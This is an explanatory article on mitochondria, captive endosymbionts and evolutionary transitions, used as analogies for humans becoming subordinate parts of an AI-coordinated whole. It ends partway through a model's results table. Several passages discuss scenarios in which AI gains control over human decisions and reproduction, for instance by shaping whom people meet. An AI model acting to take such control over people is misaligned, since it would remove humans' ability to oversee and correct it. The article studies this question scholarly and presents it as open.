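# Mitochondria, domesticated animals and sterile workers as analogies for humans under AI

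## How independent organisms become parts, and why the idea is applied to AI

Mitochondria, domesticated animals and sterile insect workers are three biological precedents for a possible future in which humans become subordinate parts, or dependants, of a larger system that artificial intelligence (AI) coordinates. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Domesticated animals descend from wild ones, and now live and often breed on terms that humans set. Worker ants normally leave no offspring, although their distant ancestors were insects that raised their own young. Some evolutionary biologists and cyberneticians think humans could undergo a similar change. They base this on a general theory of how independent organisms become parts of larger ones. The theory starts from the fact that natural selection can act at several levels at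 once.

### Selection at more than one level

Natural selection occurs in any population whose members differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and whose offspring inherit those differences. Cells inside a body meet this condition, and cancer is the result, as Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*. For example, a lung cell might acquire one mutation that speeds up its growth and another that disables *TP53*, a gene that can trigger the death of abnormal cells. The mutant divides while its neighbours do not. Its daughters inherit both mutations and take space, nutrients and oxygen from the cells around them. After thirty rounds of doubling, the single mutant has become about a billion cells. Selection among cells favours these mutants even though they may kill the body.

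According to *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, traits that help a cell compete within a body usually damage the body, and multicellular organisms could not function as wholes until selection among organisms had produced ways of suppressing selection among cells. A tumour normally dies with its host, but the body's defences against tumours pass from parent to offspring, because animals that stay free of cancer long enough to breed leave more descendants. A few tumours outlive their hosts. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils that spread from one animal to the next and have become lasting lineages of their own.

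### Individuals and transitions

An evolutionary individual is an entity that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a unit, so that natural selection acts on it as a whole. Tissues, organs and ecosystems do not meet this definition, but textbook diagrams of the levels of life often put them in the same column as cells and animals, a habit that La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*. A liver, for example, has a clear boundary and function but does not reproduce. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, also requires that the parts of an individual depend on one another, act together towards shared reproductive goals and have little conflict among themselves.

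A transition in individuality is the process by which separate evolutionary individuals become parts of a new, larger one. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, give a practical test: entities that could once reproduce independently now reproduce only within something bigger. The standard examples are these:

- Genes joined together into chromosomes.
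- Two different microbes merged into the complex (eukaryotic) cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up animals, plants and fungi.
- Single cells formed many-celled bodies.
- Solitary insects gave rise to colonies with queens and workers.

La and colleagues describe how a group gets from one state to the other. Cooperation comes first, because a group can do things that a lone member cannot. But cheats can take the benefits without contributing, so groups that evolve some way of restraining them do better. Members then specialise. No cell or insect can put all its resources into both survival and reproduction, and a group does well when some members concentrate on survival and others on reproduction. Specialists, however, can no longer survive and reproduce by themselves. Each member's fate then depends on the group's, and selection among groups grows stronger while selection within them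 weakens.

Koonin (2026) stresses in *The first major transition* that a transition suppresses competition among the parts of a group without eliminating it. All organisms still carry mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that can multiply at their host's expense, and all have evolved ways to limit them. Cancer is a failure to control the same kind of competition among cells, some of which multiply at the body's expense.

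### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions join relatives, as in many-celled bodies and insect colonies, and egalitarian transitions join unlike partners, as in the complex cell. Queller's *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* also compares how the members benefit. Relatives start out interchangeable and gain at first from their numbers, while unlike partners gain from the start because each can do something the other cannot.

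Related and unrelated partners also avoid conflict in different ways. In a body grown from one fertilised egg, the cells are genetic copies of one another, apart from new mutations. A skin cell that never contributes to an egg or sperm loses nothing in genetic terms if other cells carry the same genes into the next generation. Kinship therefore allows some members to give up breeding entirely. Unrelated partners have no such reason to give it up, since neither passes on its genes through the other's offspring. Both must go on reproducing, and their need for each other keeps conflict in check. A union of humans and AI would join unlike partners, so it would have to be held together by mutual need rather than kinship.

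"Egalitarian" describes how the partners enter the union, and they may still end up unequal. The complex cell is the leading egalitarian case, and Rainey points out how unequal it became. One partner, an archaeon (a member of a group of microbes distinct from bacteria), gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control.

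Biologists disagree about how much integration a transition requires. Koonin counts every mutually beneficial symbiosis as an egalitarian transition, which makes such transitions extremely common. Bourke's definition is stricter, and so is Rainey's condition that the combination itself must have offspring that resemble it. A looser definition makes it easier to claim that humans and AI are already on the way to a transition. Stricter criteria suit this question better, because a person who merely relies on a partner is still far from being part of it.

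### Turchin's account: a new level of control

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, told much the same history without making reproduction the centre of it. Turchin's basic step is the metasystem transition, the rise of a new level of control over systems that were previously separate. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin wrote with Cliff Joslyn, builds the definition up from a single system, S. Make some number of copies of S, possibly with variations. Unite them in a new system, S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls the behaviour and production of the S-systems. S′ is then a metasystem, and its creation is a metasystem transition. If A is the highest activity before the step, the step adds a new activity, A′:

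A′ = control of A

Turchin arranged such steps in a sequence. Movement is the control of position, a simple reflex is the control of movement, and, several steps later, human thinking is the control of association and culture is the control of thinking. The list of metasystem transitions includes multicellular bodies, but also an army formed from conscripts and a computer in which a stored program directs the arithmetic.

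These ideas became the core of the Principia Cybernetica Project, an international network that the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen co-founded in 1990. His research group in Brussels continues the work, according to CLEA's *evolution of complexity*. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Social Evolution*, Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen treat people's integration into societies as a metasystem transition that is still under way. They say language does for a society some of what nerves do for a body.

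In an earlier entry on the metasystem transition, Turchin (1991) noted that the controlling part very often consists of modified versions of the parts it controls. For example, nerve cells are specialised cells, and officers are specialised soldiers. An AI system that coordinated people would break this pattern, because it would not be a specialised person. Turchin and Joslyn also remarked in passing that a computer's hierarchy of control always has the human user on top, so there is no need to mention the user. The claim about AI is that this assumption might stop being true.

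The biologists consider the step complete when there is a new unit that reproduces, while the cyberneticians require a new level that controls. An army meets Turchin's criterion because its commanders direct its soldiers, but it fails the biologists' criterion because armies do not produce new armies that inherit their traits. An AI system that ran most human affairs would complete a metasystem transition as soon as it was in control, perhaps within a few years. A transition in individuality would take many generations and would require combinations of humans and AI that reproduce as units. Humans could therefore become subordinate to AI long before merging with it, or without ever merging.

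### The claim about humans and AI

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer compared human society to an organism at length, and the novelist Samuel Butler had already imagined machines keeping people as people keep livestock. Carmel and colleagues recount how the idea of society as an organism fell into disrepute, then revived over the past two decades or so as a question about transitions in individuality.

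In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany judged it highly improbable that humans would come to live like ants. He thought a symbiosis of humans and AI quite feasible, provided that children inherit the relevant interactions between people and their devices. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes a future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre of information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises the suggestion as humans becoming "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

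The two biologists point to three early signs, listed in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). AI systems already influence whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI while AI shapes people, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs of influence and dependence, but not yet of humans and AI reproducing as a unit. People have depended on agriculture and writing for thousands of years without merging with either.

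On Rainey's argument, having built AI would not ensure that people stayed in charge of a union with it, because selection on the combined unit would take no account of where its parts came from. Regulation would fall to whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, and humans could end up in "an essential but subordinate role", like mitochondria. Rainey has set out three routes by which such a union might form, but the argument does not show that one will, and *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) states that the work clarifies the conditions for a transition and does not predict one.

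Others have reached related conclusions. In *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*, Heylighen (2017) describes the network of people and technology as the nervous system of a worldwide social superorganism, so humans belong to both the coordinating layer and the body it coordinates. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) expects increasingly capable AI systems to connect users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more "global brain" networks with goals of their own. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that pairs of one human and one AI could become a new unit of selection, under pressures increasingly hard to reconcile with human values.

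Daniel McShea, however, whose essay closes the collection that Carmel and colleagues introduce, gives four reasons to think that no transition above the level of the single human has happened, is happening or will happen soon. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts the question but separates it from whether a human–AI composite would think as a unit, because evolving as a unit would not be enough to make it do so.

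### Five questions for any subordinate

A mitochondrion, a sheep and a worker bee are subordinate in such different ways that calling them all subordinate explains little. Asking the same five questions about each makes the cases comparable.

- Who reproduces? A part may breed freely, breed only when the whole does, breed under another's direction or not breed at all.
- Who controls? This asks which party regulates the growth, behaviour and breeding of the other, and it has an answer even where nobody has merged with anybody.
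- Who benefits? The answer can depend on whether one counts descendants or the quality of a life.
- Can the subordinate leave? The biologist Jacobus Boomsma, whose theory Bourke reviews, dates a transition from the moment when formerly independent units become irreversibly committed to their role. Before that moment a bad arrangement can still break up.
- Is it still needed? Mutual need is what protects an unrelated partner, and need can end on one side only. Rainey's phrase about an "essential" role for humans assumes that it would not.

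### Success, control and welfare

Who benefits can depend on whether benefit is measured by evolutionary success, control or welfare. Evolutionary success means leaving descendants. Control means having a say in what happens, including to oneself. Welfare is how well a creature's life goes for the creature itself.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 wild goats live on an island. Their lives average 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the animal. Settlers arrive, pen the goats, feed them and decide which ones will mate. A century later there are 10,000 goats, and their lives average 1. Measured by number of descendants, the goats have done extremely well, even though their lives are much worse on average and they have no control over where they go or which goats they breed with.

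Even whether welfare has improved depends on how one adds it up. Total welfare across all living goats has risen from 6,000 to 10,000, so someone who cares about the total could call the change an improvement. If crowding pushed the average down to −1, the total would be −10,000, and each additional goat with such a life would lower it further while still counting as evolutionary success.

Control and welfare can also vary independently. Kinder settlers might provide shade, space and medicine, and raise the average to 8, while still choosing every mate. Wild goats that fully controlled their own movements might starve in a drought. Likewise, the size and comfort of a human population under AI would not show who made its decisions, or whether it could ever take them back.

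## Mitochondria: partners that lost most of their genes

Mitochondria are the compartments in which complex cells use oxygen to release energy from food. They descend from a bacterium whose free-living relatives often have more than 5,000 genes, according to *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content*. Human mitochondria have 37 genes. A mitochondrion still contains more than 1,000 different proteins, but the cell makes the great majority of them from genes in its nucleus and moves them in. A mitochondrion cannot grow or reproduce outside a cell.

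### From bacterium to organelle

The bacterial ancestor of mitochondria entered another microbe between one and two billion years ago. Its closest known living relatives are the alphaproteobacteria, a large group of bacteria, and its host probably resembled today's Asgard archaea, as Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston (2024) explain in *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*. The host may have engulfed it as food, or it may have invaded as a parasite that lived off the host's energy. Either way, it arrived with all the genes a free-living organism needs.

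The early symbionts quickly lost many of those genes because the host's genes already did the same work. If both partners could make the same amino acid, and some of the host's supply leaked into the bacterium, a mutation that disabled the bacterium's own gene for making it would do no harm, so selection would not remove the mutation.

Other genes ended up in the host's chromosomes. In *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair*, Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues (2025) divide this process into three steps: an organelle breaks open and releases DNA, the DNA reaches the nucleus, and the cell joins it into a chromosome. The transferred copy usually stays inactive, because a bacterial gene lacks the signals that switch genes on in a nucleus. Occasionally the copy acquires such signals, and the cell starts making the protein in the fluid outside its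 mitochondria.

That protein is useless to a mitochondrion until it gets inside. As *Intercompartmental Piecewise Gene Transfer* describes, some of the relocated genes also acquired a targeting sequence, which adds a stretch of protein that directs the finished product back to the organelle. Once the nuclear copy supplied a working protein, the original gene was redundant too, and mutations could destroy it without harming the cell.

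Not every protein that a mitochondrion imports comes from a gene its ancestor passed to the nucleus, so the imported proteins outnumber the transferred genes. Veeraragavan and colleagues write that the nucleus acquired most genes for mitochondrial function by transfer or in some other way.

In most animals, offspring inherit mitochondria only from their mother. This keeps the two parents' mitochondrial DNA from mixing in one cell, and such mixing can be harmful even when each type works well alone. It also means that a mitochondrion in a male has no descendants in the next generation, however well it performs.

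### Why genes moved in one direction

An early host cell probably contained several bacteria. If one burst, the host survived and could take up its DNA, but if the host burst, all the bacteria died with it. DNA therefore tended to move from the bacteria to the host, and almost never the other way. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* calls this a gene ratchet.

In 1990 the geneticists Thorsness and Fox measured how often DNA moves between the mitochondria and the nucleus in baker's yeast. They used *URA3*, a gene that yeast needs to make uracil, a building block of RNA. They put a working copy on a small ring of DNA inside the mitochondria of yeast whose nuclear copy was broken. The gene has no effect inside a mitochondrion, so a cell could grow without added uracil only if the ring had moved to the nucleus. This happened at a rate of about 2 per 100,000 cells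 per generation. The ring also carried a gene that mitochondria need for respiration, which let the researchers test movement in the opposite direction. That rate was at least 100,000 times lower, or no more than about one in five billion.

The experiment is better evidence of the direction in which DNA moves than of how often a nucleus permanently gains a gene. *Molecular Poltergeists*, a review of such transfers, points out that the test detected DNA that had reached the nucleus, whether or not it had joined a chromosome. The test also missed any fragment shorter than the whole gene.

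Mitochondrial DNA still moves into the nucleus in humans. Wei, Schon and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes*, compared 8,201 children with both of their parents. Two had insertions of mitochondrial DNA that neither parent carried, or about one child in 4,100, although an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. Most of the distinct insertions found across the whole study were shorter than 200 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), so few could contain a working gene.

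Cells also limit how often organelle genes move into the nucleus. Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues studied this in chloroplasts, the organelles that carry out photosynthesis, whose history is similar to that of mitochondria. They gave tobacco chloroplasts an antibiotic-resistance gene that works only in the nucleus, then screened about a billion leaf cells. Plants with defective DNA repair incorporated the gene into the nucleus more often than normal plants. In one such line, this happened about once per 35 million cells per day. Normal repair closes chromosome breaks quickly, which leaves fewer places for stray DNA to be inserted.

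Selection also often favoured the nuclear copy. In many animals, mitochondrial DNA rarely recombines (different copies seldom exchange segments), so harmful mutations can build up because they are hard to separate from good genes. In vertebrates, mitochondrial DNA also often mutates about 20 times as fast as nuclear DNA. Moving genes to the nucleus saves energy too, since a cell may have to maintain thousands of copies of each mitochondrial gene. *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer* calculates that this saving holds for most organelle genes across a broad range of cell sizes. Moving genes in the other direction faces further obstacles, because organelles have no system for exporting proteins to the rest of the cell and non-coding stretches interrupt many nuclear genes.

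### The genes that stayed

Thirteen of the 37 human mitochondrial genes code for proteins, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that help build those proteins. The single-celled organism *Andalucia godoyi* has kept about 67 protein-coding genes in its mitochondria, while *Chromera velia*, which lives inside corals, has kept two.

Mitochondria may have kept some genes because the proteins they encode are difficult to deliver from elsewhere in the cell. Many of the remaining genes encode hydrophobic proteins, which repel water and sit inside membranes. If the cell made these proteins outside the mitochondrion, they might fail to get through its outer layers or go to the wrong membrane.

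Another explanation for why mitochondria kept some genes is local control. A cell can contain hundreds of mitochondria, and one may need a replacement protein that the others do not. If it has the gene for that protein, it can quickly make the protein itself, while the nucleus cannot easily direct a protein to one mitochondrion among hundreds.

Veeraragavan and colleagues tested such ideas against thousands of mitochondrial genomes. Genes were more likely to have stayed if their products were hydrophobic or sat near the centre of their group of proteins. The second result fits the idea of local control, because central parts influence how the group assembles. The team also found fewer organelle genes in parasites that live inside other organisms, where demands on the organelle are low, and more in organisms exposed to changing conditions. These are statistical patterns rather than direct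 tests, but models built on them also predicted which genes scientists could move to the nucleus in the laboratory.

### The conflict that remains

Mitochondria and the nucleus depend on each other completely, but their genes are inherited differently. Both parents pass on nuclear genes. Where only mothers pass on mitochondria, a mitochondrial mutation that harms males can spread if it is harmless or useful to females. Biologists call this effect "mother's curse".

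Plants provide the clearest example. Many plants produce both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seeds. A hypothetical plant makes 100 seeds, and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation then stops it from making pollen, and the saved resources let it make 110 seeds.

| | Normal plant | Plant without pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds produced | 100 | 110 |
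| Seeds fathered on other plants | 100 | 0 |
| Offspring that inherit its mitochondria | 100 | 110 |
| Expected offspring that inherit a given nuclear gene copy | 100 | 55 |

The last row is half the total number of seeds because each offspring has an even chance of inheriting any particular copy of a nuclear gene. The mutation raises the transmission of mitochondrial genes by 10% and cuts that of nuclear genes by almost half. Selection therefore strongly favours any nuclear gene that restores the pollen, and such restorer genes are common enough that plant breeders work with them. Breeders also use the sterility itself, because a plant without pollen cannot fertilise itself, so all of its seeds are hybrids with whichever father the breeder chooses. Veeraragavan and colleagues note that this method contributes to a large share of the world's production of many food crops.

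Competition also continues inside a single body. A variant of mitochondrial DNA that copies itself faster can spread within a cell even if it makes the cell work less well. Cells can destroy faulty mitochondria, and the way animals form eggs gives further protection. A mouse egg contains about 200,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA, but within several cell divisions after fertilisation the number per cell falls to perhaps hundreds or thousands. With so few copies, chance leaves some future eggs with many defective ones and others with hardly any, and selection can then remove the worst.

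Four of the five questions have fairly clear answers for mitochondria. They still reproduce by dividing inside the cell, but in most animals only those in eggs pass to the next generation. The nucleus controls most of what they are made of. They cannot leave, because they lack the genes for independent life. Nearly all complex cells still need them, though a few have lost them. It is harder to tell whether the partner inside benefits, and living cases of captive algae and bacteria provide better evidence on that.

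### People as the mitochondria of their machines

The microbiologist and science-fiction writer Joan Slonczewski applied this history to people in a 2013 essay, *Mitochondrial Singularity*. The singularity refers to the day when machine intelligence overtakes the human mind. Slonczewski suggested that it might already be happening gradually, with people outsourcing their abilities to machines much as mitochondria outsourced their genes to the nucleus. Writing, printing and computers have taken over much of what memory used to do, and most people can no longer remember a seven-digit number long enough to enter it into a phone. Robots shaped like baby seals now keep hospital patients company. Each time a computer takes on another task, people stop thinking of that task as really human.

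The analogy holds for the order of events. A mitochondrion lost a gene after a working copy existed elsewhere, and a driver forgets the way across town after a navigation app has started giving directions. The loss causes no immediate trouble because an outside source still provides the benefit. Dependence can build up through many such losses, none of which does noticeable damage.

Slonczewski thought machines were extending people more than replacing them, and noted that people still switch the machines on and off, at least sometimes. But if imagination draws on memory, people who let machines remember for them may also weaken their imagination. Slonczewski ends the essay by asking what essential contribution would remain human.

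The genes that stayed in mitochondria suggest one possible answer. They stayed because their products were hard to supply from outside or because control had to be local, regardless of how important they had been to the bacterium's earlier way of life. If people followed the same pattern, they would keep the tasks that were hardest to hand over to machines. These might include raising children or caring for the sick, but they might equally be dull physical jobs.

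In the version that Rainey and Hochberg propose, humans would contribute reproduction, energy and bodies that can act in the physical world, and a decentralised AI would coordinate their behaviour, memory and decisions. They ask readers to imagine an AI spread through the world's institutions, where it advises people and mediates between them. It does not copy itself, but it would probably modify its own code in response to what happens around it.

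This division of roles only partly matches the cell. AI would resemble the nucleus in holding information and regulating the whole, and humans would loosely resemble mitochondria in supplying energy. Mitochondria produce the molecules that power most of the cell's work, and few cells have a substitute for them. People supply energy by building and running power stations, which machines might one day do instead. A human role based on energy would therefore be less secure than a mitochondrion's.

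A cell's reproduction depends on both partners, but in the proposed composite humans would do all the reproducing. The composite would end if people stopped having children, so humans would have more bargaining power than a mitochondrion has. However, an AI system that did not itself reproduce could still gain some control over human reproduction by influencing who met whom, who could afford a family and how children grew up.

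Rainey and Hochberg also acknowledge that the complex cell came from two lineages that had each reproduced independently, whereas AI arose within human culture, like agriculture or language. This difference affects the comparison with gene transfer, because knowledge moves easily in both directions between people and AI. A model can learn algebra from textbooks and then teach it to a student, but genes moved from the nucleus back to the mitochondria too rarely for Thorsness and Fox to detect.

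### Whether the builders would stay in control

Rainey argues from earlier evolutionary transitions that people could lose control of a union with the AI they built. In every known transition in individuality, the parts have lost autonomy as the whole became an individual. Genes joined in a chromosome no longer replicate independently, and most cells in an animal's body leave reproduction to the cells that produce eggs and sperm. If human–AI composites competed, the ones that AI regulated would spread if they reproduced more successfully than the others. Rainey writes that the lineage that starts a transition is not guaranteed "the commanding position in the resulting individual".

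The argument is sound as far as it goes, because selection acts on what a part does, not on who made it. The complex cell is less helpful as a precedent for an initiator losing control, because nobody knows which partner started the association. If the bacterium invaded as a parasite, the initiator became subordinate, as Rainey fears humans will, but if the archaeon swallowed the bacterium, the initiator kept control. Neither partner built the other, so the case also cannot show what happens to an initiator that builds its partner, as humans build AI.

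A more useful lesson is how the host's genome became the centre. It was the one place where DNA from many bacteria could accumulate, and it kept that DNA when any one of them died. AI is in a similar position relative to people. A model trained on the work of millions of people retains what it learned from each after they retire or die, while no single person can absorb what all the others know. This may make AI well placed to coordinate, whether or not selection ever acts on a composite.

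The argument also assumes that composites reproduce and compete over generations, which they do not yet do. Selection could not favour composites in which AI had control until that happened. In the meantime, because people make AI, they could still decide what AI systems may do, through design, law and the choice of what to hand over.

### Is losing a skill like losing a gene?

Slonczewski's comparison predicts that people will get worse at tasks they have handed to machines. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors in Poland and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the software arrived at their clinics and some after. The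 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same months, such as a different mix of patients. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) classes such evidence as a signal that needs further testing.

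A later trial in Norway found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers withdrew it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

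| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All doctors | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The trial could have missed a modest decline, since the results for experienced doctors were compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp. Together, the two studies leave open whether AI makes doctors worse at this task.

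Experiments have found effects within a single session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did better on the first 12 problems. After the researchers removed it, this group solved fewer problems and skipped more than the comparison group. Some of these people may have been unable to do fractions to begin with, which the assistant would have hidden, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill. People who have just lost a helpful tool may simply be less willing to make an effort.

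AI may also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who had done more of the reasoning themselves improved more. People chose how often to ask, so part of the difference may reflect existing differences between them. The pattern still fits the explanation that practice builds skill and AI replaces some of the practice.

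All of this differs considerably from the loss of a gene. A doctor who has become less observant can still practise without the software, and the doctor's children inherit neither the skill nor its decline. A mitochondrion that loses a gene passes the loss to all its descendants. Mitochondria have rarely gained genes. One example is a DNA-repair gene in the mitochondria of some corals, which probably arrived by way of a virus.

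The human equivalent of gene loss would have to occur across a whole society. If hospitals stopped training doctors to examine patients without AI, the last doctors who could do it would eventually retire. Their successors could still learn the skill from books and recordings if they had a reason and the time, but they would have no experienced colleagues to teach them.

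## Captive algae and bacteria: does the partner inside benefit?

The ancestors of mitochondria joined another cell more than a billion years ago, so no one can observe whether they gained from it. The present relationship is a poor guide, because both partners have evolved since then. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, warn against assuming that the two helped each other at the start just because their descendants cooperate now.

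Younger partnerships provide better evidence because some endosymbionts, organisms that live inside another organism's body or cells, can still live alone. Researchers can separate these from their hosts and measure how each partner does without the other. The partnership is a mutualism if both leave more offspring together than apart, and exploitation if one gains at the other's expense. In *The symbiont side of symbiosis* (2014), Garcia and Gerardo found that few biologists had tested the long-held assumption that microbes gain food or shelter by living inside a host, and that nobody knew whether most such microbes benefit.

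### Algae inside a single-celled host

*Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled freshwater organism that eats bacteria and carries green algae called *Chlorella* inside it. The algae use light to make sugar and pass more than half of the carbon they capture to the host. The host gives them nitrogen, which they need to make proteins and chlorophyll, so the trade looks fair.

To test whether both partners benefit from living together, Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, grew *Paramecium* with and without algae at light levels of 0, 15, 24 and 48 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. Some cultures had plenty of bacteria to eat and others had few. They measured how fast the host populations grew. They also took algae out of their hosts, grew them alone at the same light levels, and compared their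 numbers with the total living inside hosts, calculated by multiplying the average number of algae per host by the number of hosts.

| Light | Hosts with algae, compared with hosts without | Algae per host |
|---|---|---|
| None | Worse: they died faster than they reproduced | Fewer than in low light |
| Low | No better | Most |
| High | Grew about two to five times as fast | Fewest |

The fivefold advantage came in bright light with little food, when the sugar from the algae mattered most.

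The algae did not benefit at any light level. When they lived alone, their numbers rose steadily as the light got brighter. Inside hosts, their numbers peaked in low light and fell in bright light, so captivity harmed them most in the conditions where their hosts gained most. Lowe and colleagues concluded that the host exploits the algae. A 2019 review by Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, reports that some of the same researchers found similar patterns in *Paramecium* from different parts of the world.

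The review describes an even larger difference for the algae that live in corals. They double in number about every 3 days when free, but every 70 to 100 days inside a coral. In 70 days, a free alga with unlimited space and no enemies could have more than eight million descendants, while a captive one would have two.

### How the host limits its algae

A *Paramecium* encloses each alga in its own compartment, so it can control each one individually. It can digest algae, restrict their cell division and probably limit their supply of nitrogen. In bright light each alga makes more sugar, so the host needs fewer algae and less nitrogen to support them. In the dark the algae make no sugar but still use nitrogen. The Microbiology Society's *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?* compares supporting them in the dark to a business paying workers who do no work.

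Control by the host is a likelier explanation than direct harm from bright light, because the algae that Lowe and colleagues grew alone did best in bright light. Captive algae also used light less efficiently than free ones, as they would if they were short of nitrogen. The researchers could not measure the flow of nitrogen, so this part of the explanation is less certain.

Some algae escaped and lived freely in the liquid around the hosts, perhaps after a host died or expelled them. Escapes were most common in low light, when the hosts gained nothing from keeping algae. The researchers found no escaped algae in bright light, when leaving would have helped the algae most and hurt the hosts most.

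### Bacteria that the host replaces

*Euplotes*, another single-celled organism, often carries bacteria called *Polynucleobacter*. It needs them to survive, and in one species removing them stops it from reproducing, according to the review *Act together*. The bacteria may perform a metabolic function that the host has lost.

*Polynucleobacter* also has free-living strains, which are abundant in fresh water around the world (Boscaro, Vannini and Petroni, 2013, *Polynucleobacter necessarius, a model for genome reduction*). The captives have more broken genes and smaller genomes, of 1.7 to 1.8 million base pairs against 2.1 to 2.5 million (*Cellular interactions and evolutionary origins of endosymbiotic relationships with ciliates*). They do not return to open water. Vannini and Petroni (2007, *Endosymbiosis in statu nascendi*) concluded that the captive and free bacteria are separate strains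 rather than two stages of one life cycle.

In 2017 a team led by the biologists Vittorio Boscaro and Patrick Keeling compared the genomes of several captive bacterial strains and found that they had descended independently from free-living ancestors. The researchers inferred from the genomes, without observing any replacements, that *Euplotes* repeatedly takes in fresh bacteria, uses them and later replaces them. "They're being replaced, just like you change your clothes," Keeling said in UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017). He also compared the arrangement to death row, because the bacteria are safe and well fed for a while but their lineage has no future. Boscaro said the bacteria gain no advantage from it.

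Captive lineages decay partly because few bacteria fit inside one host. A slightly harmful mutation that selection would probably remove from a large population can spread by chance in a small one. Genes the bacteria don't need inside the host can also break without doing harm, as in the ancestors of mitochondria. Over many generations the bacteria accumulate damage, and a fresh strain may then serve the host better. Another *Euplotes* endosymbiont may be near the start of this process. Giannotti, Boscaro and colleagues found in *At the threshold of symbiosis* (2022) that its genome is almost identical to that of a bacterium that grows on its own in the laboratory.

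A captive can also lose its independence more quickly if the same mutation helps it inside the host and harms it outside. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers passed glowing bacteria for many generations through a squid species new to the bacteria. Mutations in a single gene made the bacteria better at living in the squid and worse at living without it.

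### Dependence and benefit

Keeling and the biologist John McCutcheon argued in 2017 that mutual dependence does not show mutual benefit. Once each partner has lost the ability to live alone, separating them will harm both, whether or not both gained from coming together. A textbook chapter, *Endosymbiosis* (2022), cites their work and applies this caution even to mitochondria. Mitochondria and their cells can rarely live apart, but which of them benefits and which loses can depend on the point of reference.

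*Symbiosis Without Mutualism and the Merger of Lineages in Evolution* (Law and Dieckmann, 1997) uses a mathematical model to show how a victim can evolve to depend on an exploiter that gives it nothing. The exploiter takes resources from the victim whenever the two live together. The victim evolves defences that reduce its losses but make it more likely to die when it lives alone. Eventually free-living victims die faster than they reproduce. Selection then favours victims whose offspring are born inside the partnership.

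Law and Dieckmann define the two terms by population size. A species has become more dependent if its population without the partner is smaller after they evolve together than it was before. It has benefited if its population with the partner, after they evolve together, is larger than its original population without the partner. One run of the model gave these populations:

| | Exploiter alone | Exploiter with partner | Victim alone | Victim with partner |
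|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evolving together | 4,500 | 7,001 | 4,500 | 1,154 |
| After evolving together | 4,500 | 5,482 | 212 | 2,531 |

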